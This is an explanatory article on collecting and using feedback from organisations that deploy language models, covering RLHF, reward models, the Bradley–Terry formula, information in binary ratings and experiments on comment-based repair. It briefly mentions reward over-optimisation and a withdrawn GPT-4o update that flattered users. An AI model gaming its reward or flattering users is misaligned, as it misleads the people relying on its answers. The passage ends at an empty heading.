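# Collecting and using written and example-based feedback from organisations that deploy AI models

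## How feedback from deployers reaches a model

Deployer feedback is information that organisations using a language model provide about the model's errors. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and can change those weights. A deployer uses the model in its own service or work, such as a bank with a customer assistant or a hospital that drafts letters with it. End users are the people who type the questions. The affected community is everyone the model's outputs affect, including people who never use it.

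Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) identified similar stakeholders in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose training method was later used for ChatGPT. They list the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products and the wider population affected. Most experiments on learning from feedback, including theirs, use feedback from paid annotators, chat users or other language models, so readers can only infer whether the findings apply to deployers such as banks or hospitals.

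### Who sees what of a fault

In a hypothetical example, a housing-advice charity runs a chatbot for tenants on top of a developer's model. A tenant asks how long she has to respond to an eviction notice. The chatbot answers 28 days, which is the period for a different kind of tenancy, when she has only 14. A week later, one of the charity's caseworkers gives her the right date, and she goes back to the chat and presses thumbs-down.

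A tenant who gets a wrong date from the model on a charity's website knows that she nearly lost her home because of it, but not why the answer was wrong or whether other tenants got the same one. Her children could lose their home too, but they have no way to give feedback. The charity's caseworker knows the rule and may have met three other people that month with the same wrong date, which would make it a fault (a distinct error that recurs) rather than a one-off mistake. The charity also knows what instructions and documents it gives the model, which may be the source of the error. The developer can change the model's weights and compare its behaviour across many deployers, but all it sees of this fault is at most a conversation and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It may not see even that, because the feedback button is on the charity's website and the click stays in the charity's logs until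 someone forwards it.

When someone does click, the rating can come with some context. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the researchers could analyse all the turns before a rated message. They warn that people who click are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from ordinary ones. In the charity's case, the earlier turns would show the question but not that 14 days was right.

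Annotators have the same trouble with context. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

### The points at which feedback can act

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. The training that turns such a model into an assistant is called post-training, and it offers most of the opportunities for feedback.

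In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example answers and adjusts the weights so that each successive word of the example becomes more probable. A caseworker's own answer to the tenant's question could be one of these examples. Lambert says this stage mostly teaches format and basic instruction-following.

Reward modelling works from judgements instead of examples. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting how much people would like them. In reinforcement learning, the main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the score only approximates real quality, too much training on it can raise the score while making the answers worse,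 which is called over-optimisation. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned starting model.

Direct preference training adjusts the main model without using a separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

RLHF is a smaller part of post-training than it was in 2022. Lambert now counts it as one component alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, such as a sum or code that has to run. A program could in principle check a deadline that follows from a fixed rule, but not whether the advice was clear enough for a frightened tenant to act on.

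The remaining routes for feedback do not change the model's weights. A deployer can add instructions to the prompt, the text that the model receives before each question. The charity could add one the same afternoon, telling the model to ask which kind of tenancy it is before naming a date. Prompts can improve a model's answers considerably. In the InstructGPT study, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3, its predecessor without feedback training, 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers added well-chosen examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts. But a prompt fixes a fault in only one deployment, so every other housing service using the same model would still have it.

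Feedback can also become a test. The developer stores the tenant's question with the correct deadline, keeps it out of training and puts it to each new version. The results help the developer decide whether to release the new version, hold it back or withdraw it after release. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that had made the model flatter its users. The prompt is the only one of these routes that the charity normally controls, and the others depend on what it manages to communicate to the developer.

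### Nine forms of feedback

The forms below run roughly from poorest to richest. The entries in the middle column all belong to the constructed charity example.

| Form | What the person gives | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary rating | Thumbs-down on the 28-day answer | One click |
| Pairwise preference | "The second answer is better" | Reading two answers |
| Ranking | An order for four or more answers | Reading and sorting them all |
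| Score | 2 out of 7 for accuracy | Reading one answer with a scale in mind |
| Tagged reason | "28 days" highlighted, "factually wrong" ticked | Finding the passage and a label that fits |
| Comment | "That period is for another kind of tenancy; hers is 14 days" | Knowing what is wrong and wording it |
| Correction | The same answer, edited to give the right deadline | Knowing the right answer and checking the rest |
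| Demonstration | A full answer by a caseworker | Writing from nothing |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria, such as "establishes the kind of tenancy before naming a date" | Stating a rule for answers nobody has seen yet |

The order is only rough, because a correction shows what the output should have been without explaining why, and a comment can explain the problem without supplying the fix. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts feedback by what the person is trying to do: evaluate the behaviour, instruct the system by showing what it should have done, or describe a general rule. Ratings, preferences, rankings and scores only evaluate. Evaluation is the dominant kind of feedback for language models, especially in the form of preferences, mostly because it is convenient. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen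 and colleagues (2024) find that relative judgements are easy to collect but carry little information, while feedback on the properties of a single answer carries more but is harder to get.

Users rarely give a thumbs up or down, even though it takes almost no effort. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of their conversations. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests taking this rarity into account when interpreting optional ratings, because someone who rarely rates probably feels strongly when they do. The same can't be assumed of an annotator who has to rate everything.

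Two papers report how long the richer forms of feedback take to produce. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) timed experienced annotators working on short summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing between two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average. Writing a comment on the most important shortcoming of one took about three times as long, at 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary from scratch took 195.5. I would not expect the gap between the last two to be so small in other tasks, because the ideal summary was limited to 48 tokens (word fragments), or a couple of sentences. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), annotators wrote whole example conversations in which each answer had to rest on retrieved documents. The in-house annotators all reported spending at least 45 minutes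 per conversation, though most of the external ones reported less.

Tagged reasons seem to take little extra time by comparison. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in two long answers, tick reasons for each, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds a pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The annotators evidently spent most of that time reading. A tenant or caseworker has already read the answer, so tagging might add little time for them, but nobody in the study was in that position. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether the person who asked for the answer could mark passages instead of clicking thumbs up or down.

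According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the popularity of pairwise preferences rests on an assumption that people find comparing easier than scoring. The same figures bear on that assumption, since comparing long answers took seven minutes and the annotators' choices agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Correcting an answer takes more effort than any other kind of feedback except writing the whole answer. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write comments of two to ten sentences, then had other annotators use the comments to edit the answers. Some of the early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers also left out answers that most annotators had found unhelpful throughout, since those needed a complete rewrite, which is a demonstration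 rather than a correction.

### From choices to a score

A reward model produces numbers, and a pairwise preference is only a choice. The usual bridge between them is a formula that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each a single number, its reward, written r(A) and r(B). The predicted probability that a person picks A is P = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

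Training infers rewards from people's choices. The developer adjusts the reward model to make those choices probable by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the chosen answer's reward is already 2 higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is about 0.13 and the weights change little, but if it is 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the weights change much more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not affect it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that human demonstrations averaged 0.

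Other forms of feedback can go through the same formula, but some information is lost. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers often reduce richer ratings in this way to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards how far apart the two were. Jiang and colleagues describe a partial remedy from the reward models for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, a margin term that makes a strongly preferred answer outscore the other by more.

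A lone thumbs-down does not fit the formula, because there is no second answer to compare. The developer can train a classifier on good and bad labels, or generate another answer and have an annotator compare the two. The comparison then depends heavily on what the annotator knows. If an annotator who knows no housing law prefers the answer that confidently states 28 days, r rises for the answer with the wrong deadline, and the formula has no term for whether the annotator knew enough to judge.

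### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The human judgements used to train InstructGPT came from only about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked answers for the reward model, which used 33,000. The training worked very well by the researchers' chosen measure, as annotators preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

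Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons because of cost. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would often have chosen differently. The researchers acknowledge that having several contractors label the same comparison could have shown where no single model would suit everybody.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the training aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", and not to human values more broadly. The contractors who labelled the data were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model, through the labelling instructions and their answers to contractors' questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because they supplied most of the prompts. Most of these customers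 had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They noted that customers' interests can differ from those of end users, for instance when a customer wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform. They also suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labellers from that group might deserve more weight.

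Annotation has since grown a great deal. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries and assigned three to five to each task, but these annotators were still judging strangers' conversations with a chatbot. The InstructGPT prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out the models, and the researchers used no data from customers' live services.

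## What a one-bit rating leaves out

Information theory measures how much a signal tells someone in bits. It starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a question before the signal arrives. If the possible answers to the question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and one yes-or-no question settles it. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, are enough to find the true one. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces the entropy:

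I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is what the developer wants to know, Y is the feedback, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains given the feedback. A signal with two possible values supplies at most 1 bit on average, and usually much less.

### Two calculations

If a developer has no idea which of two answers is better, the choice of an annotator who is right 75% of the time leaves the developer 75% sure. The developer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits, so the comparison supplies 0.19 bits. A majority vote of five such annotators, working independently, would be right about 90% of the time.

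The contractors who compared answers for the InstructGPT data agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one answer in every pair was truly better and the contractors erred independently, each of them was right about 84% of the time, and each comparison supplied about 0.36 bits of information. These figures are probably too high, since people who share a gap in their knowledge tend to make the same mistake.

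Suppose the chatbot in the constructed charity example has exactly one of eight equally likely faults, such as assuming the wrong kind of tenancy or counting from the wrong day. The entropy, or uncertainty about which fault it has, is 3 bits. A caseworker who always names the fault correctly gives all 3 bits. If tenants are equally likely to press thumbs-down whichever fault it is, a thumbs-down gives 0 bits, because all eight faults remain equally likely.

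If a caseworker names the right fault 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other seven faults, the report still leaves some uncertainty. Whether the caseworker is right accounts for 0.72 bits, and which of the other seven faults it is when the caseworker is wrong accounts for another 0.2 × log₂ 7 = 0.56 bits. The report therefore supplies 3 − 1.28, or about 1.7 bits.

The figure of zero bits for the thumbs-down holds only if all the faults provoke clicks equally often. If tenants always pressed it for one particular fault and never for the other seven, the presence or absence of a click would carry 0.54 bits. The 0.19 bits about which answer is better also can't be compared with the 1.7 bits about which fault to fix, because the two calculations concern different questions. Entropy also doesn't measure importance, so a fault that leads to someone losing her home counts the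 same as a misplaced comma.

### What the click does not record

For the 28-day answer in the constructed example, a thumbs-down leaves out at least five things:

- The reason. The tenant may have objected to the date, or to a curt tone.
- The size of the harm. She nearly lost her home, but her click looks the same as one from a tenant who disliked the greeting.
- The location of the error. "28 days" is two words in a long answer, and everything else in it may be right.
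- The remedy. Knowing that 28 is wrong does not tell the developer that 14 is right.
- Her circumstances. A tenant with the other kind of tenancy could ask the same question, get the same answer and be right to press thumbs-up.

Accurate ratings can look like noise when the rater's circumstances aren't recorded. If tenants are split evenly between the two kinds of tenancy and all of them rate correctly, the 28-day answer gets 50% approval, and the developer may attribute that to careless clicking. Pairwise preferences have the same weakness. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such data encode only the probability that one answer beats another in a given context. That probability averages over anything the recorded context omits.

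Turning the probabilities into scores also assumes that each answer has a single number and that the differences between these numbers reproduce all the probabilities. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers exist. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley–Terry formula then produces the nearest set of probabilities that fits the formula. Even where the formula holds exactly, the scores are only relative, so they can't show whether the winning answer was good.

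One way to recover the reason is to ask for it along with the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which features of two options mattered as well as which option was better. In their main example, someone chooses between mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. If she mentions only colour and shape, the researchers infer that weight does not matter to her. They then swap the two mushrooms' weights, keep her choice, and add the result as a new training pair. Each unmentioned feature doubles the number of pairs, so five such features turn one comparison into as many as 32. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than choices alone required, and in a user study the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

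With a deployer's complaints, it is riskier to infer that a feature doesn't matter because it wasn't mentioned. A caseworker who mentions only the deadline would probably still prefer the answer with the right date if the two answers swapped tones, so each new pair is sound. But across many such pairs, each tone appears in the preferred answer as often as in the rejected one, and a reward model trained on them would give tone no weight. The caseworker may well care about tone but have had something more urgent to report. Peng and colleagues also assume that an option's value is the sum of separate values for its features, which they acknowledge does not always hold.

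### Identical rankings, opposite best choices

Ordinal feedback gives only an order, such as "A is better than B", while cardinal feedback also gives the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method with only ordinal feedback can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Their proof needs just two models and two prompts.

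Suppose models A and B behave identically except on two prompts. One is the tenant's question about her eviction notice, for which A gives the right deadline and B the wrong one. The other asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, where A's tone is clumsy and B's is good. To use invented numbers, a developer tuning the model for the housing charity might rate the severity of the wrong deadline at 100 and the clumsy tone at 1. If the customer were instead a company that drafts scripts for a television drama, the wrong deadline might rate only 1, because nobody will act on it, and the clumsy tone 5, because a writer has to redo the letter.

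| | Deadline prompt | Letter prompt | Better model overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking, for either customer | A above B | B above A | Cannot be determined |
| Housing charity | A by 100 | B by 1 | A by 99 |
| Television drama | A by 1 | B by 5 | B by 4 |

The rankings are the same for both customers, so a method trained on them returns the same model for both. If it returns A, it is wrong for the drama, and if it returns B, it is wrong for the charity. Collecting more rankings does not help, because they would also be identical. The problem occurs even when raters agree, since each case involves only one set of priorities.

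The total damage from a fault also depends on how often it occurs. For the charity, 200 clumsy letters do more damage than one wrong deadline. The developer can count the letters, but it can't work out the total from rankings because they don't show how much damage each fault does.

Training does make trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average fit improved, but 27% of the comparisons fit worse at the end than at the start. The data contained no information about which comparisons mattered less.

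Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one answer over another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. They are responding to the idea that the Bradley–Terry formula seems to offer a way round the theorem, whose proof treats each ranking as fixed. Real people sometimes choose differently, and the formula converts the frequency of their choices into a strength of preference. But nearly everyone would choose an answer over the same answer with an obvious misspelling, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs, but the pooled frequencies would still be a poor guide to importance.

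### Putting a price on the difference

To measure the size of each preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. The annotators judged over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset of conversations published by Anthropic. They said informally that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6–10% longer.

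The amounts seem sensible at the extremes. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one answer listed several common programming data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately and differed mainly in formality.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. DPO, trained on the choices alone, favoured the annotator's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases. A version trained on the amounts did so in 90%. Rankings were therefore enough most of the time, which is consistent with the theorem because it only rules out a ranking-based method that always succeeds. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, counting a tie as right for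 both.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the whole dataset. On unseen pairs it gave the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, almost the same as DPO's 51.1%. When they weighted each pair by the amount the annotator had named, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on the amounts apparently made the model better on important pairs but worse on style, which would suit a housing charity but might not suit a scriptwriter.

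I would be cautious about using willingness to pay with affected communities. The method assumes a given sum is worth the same to everyone, but a tenant behind on rent may have very little to offer for the answer that saves her home. Whitfill and Slocum put annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but it would also remove real differences in how much they stand to lose.

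### What location and remedy are worth

An amount of money still does not show where an answer went wrong or how to fix it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that gives an answer, receives a comment on it and tries again, without ever seeing a score. They measure how hard this is with the transfer eluder dimension, which extends an earlier measure for learning from scores.

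Several accounts of what makes a good answer may fit all the comments so far. If two of them would score a new answer differently, the comments have not yet determined that answer's value. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible series of answers in which each answer's value is still undetermined after comments on all the earlier ones. A small dimension means that a few comments are enough to determine the value of every other answer. If the comments are random text, the dimension is infinite because they don't rule out any account.

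In symbols, η is one such account, or hypothesis, and r_η(a) is the score it gives to answer a. A loss ℓ(a, o, η), between 0 and 1, measures how badly η conflicts with comment o on answer a. A new answer a is unsettled, at tolerance ε, if there are two hypotheses η and η′ that meet both of these conditions:

- When η′ generates the comments on the earlier answers, the expected loss of η, summed over those answers, exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most ε².
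- The two hypotheses still disagree about the new answer, with |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

Xu and colleagues consider a solution with L steps, where each step has |S| candidates and only one sequence is correct. In the constructed charity example, good advice might take four steps: identify the tenancy, find the rule, count from the right day and say what to do next. With ten candidates for each step, the dimensions are roughly as follows, ignoring constant factors.

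| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | Four steps, ten candidates each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether every step is right | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

The gap arises because a learner that receives only "wrong" may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If the feedback also identifies the first step as right and the second as wrong, the learner can try ten candidates for one step at a time. If the feedback includes a correction, the learner doesn't have to search.

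Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores if the comments are discriminative. Comments are discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses would score an answer differently, the comment on that answer also lets the learner tell them apart. A comment such as "lovely and friendly" on the 28-day answer fails this condition, because it fits the right deadline and the wrong one equally well.

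Their main theorem concerns an algorithm called HELiX, which discards hypotheses that conflict with the comments and tries the most promising of those left. Its regret is the total reward it misses over T attempts compared with always giving the best answer. This regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from a term for the number of distinct hypotheses and some logarithmic factors. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because halving its upper bound takes 16 times as many attempts.

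The theorem rests on three assumptions. The learner must be able to determine how good an answer would be if a given hypothesis were true, and to detect when a hypothesis conflicts with a comment. The comments must also be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits them on average at least as well as any other. A caseworker who still uses last year's rule breaks the third assumption every time, and the learner would then quickly converge on the wrong deadline.

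The dimension is an analytical tool that nobody can compute for a real language model. It can also overstate how hard learning is. If a comment states the best answer and reveals nothing about the others, the dimension may be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment. The theory covers a model that keeps the comments in its prompt, so the gap between 10,000 and 4 does not directly apply to training that changes the weights. In tests on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX beat ordinary step-by-step prompting. Those tests compared ways to use feedback, and separate experiments have compared comments with ratings.

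### The case for simple ratings

Richer feedback is better only if the extra detail is reliable. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that discarding detail can improve a ranking. In their model, many people compare two items and grade how strongly they prefer one, for example from "slightly" to "strongly". The graded version adds up the grades and puts the item with the higher total first. The binarised version counts each person as +1 or −1, whatever grade they gave. With enough comparisons, the binarised version is less likely to get the order wrong, and the ratio of its error probability to the graded version's falls to zero as comparisons increase. The same holds for the expected error in a ranking of many items.

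For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and everyone is equally likely to grade their preference 1 or 4, whichever answer they prefer. With 100 people, adding up the grades puts the wrong answer first about 4% of the time. Counting how many people prefer each answer does so about 2% of the time, because a few random 4s can no longer outweigh the majority.

The result depends heavily on how the model generates grades. The probability of grade k, which is positive for one item and negative for the other, is proportional to

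exp(φ(sign(k) · γ) + ψ(k))

where γ is the true gap in quality, φ is an increasing function and ψ sets how common each grade is. The gap γ appears only alongside the sign of k. Once the direction of a preference is known, then, the grade carries no information about the size of the gap: someone comparing a right deadline with a wrong one is as likely to answer "slightly" as someone comparing two greetings. On that assumption the grades are pure noise, and discarding them cannot lose anything.

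Xu, Zhang and Wang motivate the model with three datasets in which extreme grades are rarer than mild ones. This pattern supports a particular shape for ψ but does not show that grades are unrelated to the gap. One dataset contains the winning margins from an NBA season, in which much stronger teams presumably won by more.

In a test on film ratings from the MovieLens website, binarised comparisons also predicted unseen preferences more accurately. But the test scored only the direction of each preference, which favoured a method that follows the majority. The test and the theorem it accompanies concern putting items in order, so they do not conflict with the theorem about the two models, which concerns trade-offs between prompts. If a deployer's severity grades are mostly noise, the developer may do better without them, but has to check this on the deployer's own data.

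People also distort absolute scores in ways that comparisons may avoid. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the average rating is the square of the true quality. Two good answers with qualities of 0.9 and 0.8 then get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, while two poor ones with qualities of 0.2 and 0.1 get 0.04 and 0.01. The true gap is 0.1 in both pairs, but the gap in ratings is nearly six times as large for the good answers. When this kind of bias is strong enough, learning from comparisons has better theoretical guarantees than learning from ratings.

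However, when Ji and colleagues assumed equally strong bias and uncertainty in the comparisons, the provable advantage disappeared. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people being more accurate when they compare, which is an empirical question and probably varies with the task. It also supports the thumbs-down less than the pairwise preference, because a thumbs-down is a score on a two-point scale and each person decides how bad an answer has to be before they click.

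### What response times add

A choice between two answers also takes a measurable amount of time, which software can record without asking the rater for anything more. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to estimate how strong a preference is. They borrow a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The larger the difference in reward, the faster the evidence builds. With the threshold set to 1, the model implies that

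r = E[Y] / E[T]

where r is the difference in reward between the two options, Y is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, T is the decision time, and E denotes an average.

Decision times add the most information when people almost always choose the same option. In this model, people choose the better option 99.8% of the time when r is 3 and more than 99.99% of the time when r is 6. Telling these two values of r apart from choices alone would take thousands of comparisons, but the average decision time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17 in the model's units. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are available, but only polynomially when decision times are available too.

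The experiments show that the method works if people behave as the model describes. They do not test whether people do, because the researchers simulated the response times from the same model, even for a dataset of real image comparisons. Response times are also harder to use for text because they include reading time, which depends on the length and difficulty of the answers.

Speed also reflects how easy a difference is to spot, which may have little to do with how much it matters. A caseworker can see a misspelling at a glance but may need ten minutes with the regulations to establish that 28 days is wrong, and under the model, that delay would indicate a weak preference. The tenant in the constructed example provides no useful response time, because she did not press thumbs-down until a week later.

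## Experiments that compare comments with binary ratings

A comment can contain far more information than a binary rating, but it is useless if a model can't act on it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether models can act on feedback by planting errors in good answers and having models revise them with different amounts of feedback.

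### Repairing planted errors

The researchers took 500 difficult user requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed were right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then corrupted each answer in four separate ways:

- Swapping cause and effect, so that higher interest rates cause the inflation that prompted them.
- Deleting an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts.
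- Replacing a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one.
- Reversing a logical condition, so that an installation proceeds only if the user is not an administrator.

This produced 2,000 corrupted answers. Annotators checked 64 of them and confirmed that 92% were wrong. The method worked less well on creative writing, where 59% of the 32 answers they checked were wrong, so the main results exclude that category.

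Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short, casual user comments for each corrupted answer. The first said only that the answer was wrong, the second identified the problem, and the third explained how to fix it. The same model and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with about 8 billion weights, then revised the answers with and without these comments. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the correct fix and checked whether each revision had made it. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.81.

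| Comment given to the revising model | Large model: errors repaired | Small model: errors repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.85% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare statement that a problem exists, the closest equivalent of a thumbs-down, produced about a third of the gain from a full comment (3.4 of 9.3 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 of 31.6 for the small one). The large model gained less mainly because it had fewer errors left to repair. A full comment removed 68% of the errors the large model missed without feedback and 62% of those the small model missed.

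Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two weaker kinds of comment on only 100 requests for each type of error, so the large model's 3.4-point difference could be mostly chance. Their appendix also gives different figures for that model: 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when told what the problem was. For errors that swapped cause and effect, saying only that the answer was wrong lowered the repair rate by 5.2 points, although this could also be chance.

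The paper's main text gives a third pair of figures for the small model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with a full comment. These match neither the results for difficult requests nor the results that include creative writing (40.4% and 76.7%), and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. They may come from an earlier run. The gain is between 31.6 and 36.3 points in all three versions, so the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

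How much a comment helps also depends on the model. In a preliminary test on about 400 answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B repaired 48.5% of errors without feedback, about the same as the small model, but only 54.7% with a full comment.

The simulated comments were better than most real ones would be, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comments. They always concerned a real fault, and the full comments always gave the right fix. A real caseworker may misremember a rule, and a real tenant may complain about the wrong sentence. The experiment also did not update any model weights. In the constructed charity example, a comment used this way would correct one tenant's answer during her conversation, but the next tenant could still get the wrong deadline.

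### Comments from real conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with comments from ShareLM, a collection of public conversations with chatbots. One model searched the conversations for messages in which users corrected, questioned or complained about an answer, or repeated their request. Another discarded comments that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept the remaining 48%.

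With the comments, the large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of 1,000 real cases, up from 70%, and the small model did so in 53%, up from 26%. These gains resemble those for planted errors, but the measurement is much weaker. Annotators checked 63 cases, and their agreement with the automatic verdicts was low (kappa 0.24). In addition, the verdicts recorded whether a revision did what the user asked, but nobody had established that the user was right.

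### When the judge prefers the unrepaired answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, to compare the large model's revisions. It rated the revision made without feedback as better 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback as better 27.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The judge may have been right, because the large model often fixed the error without feedback and could then improve something else.

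They therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. In these cases, the judge should always have chosen the revision made with feedback.

| Revising model and data | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large model, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% |
| Large model, real conversations | 215 | 34.0% |
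| Small model, real conversations | 274 | 54.0% |

The results for real conversations have the measurement weakness described above, because the same automatic verdicts determined which answers counted as repaired. The results for planted errors are more reliable, but even there the judge missed nearly half of the large model's repairs.

One explanation is that models have trouble recognising errors they could not fix on their own. The researchers tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it needed the comment.

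Style also seems to affect the judges' choices. When the original and corrupted answers differed by little more than the error, judges preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. They did much worse when the revisions also differed in wording and layout, and revisions made without feedback contained relatively more style changes. A developer who tests feedback with an LLM judge could therefore wrongly conclude that comments don't help.

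### Complaints as training data

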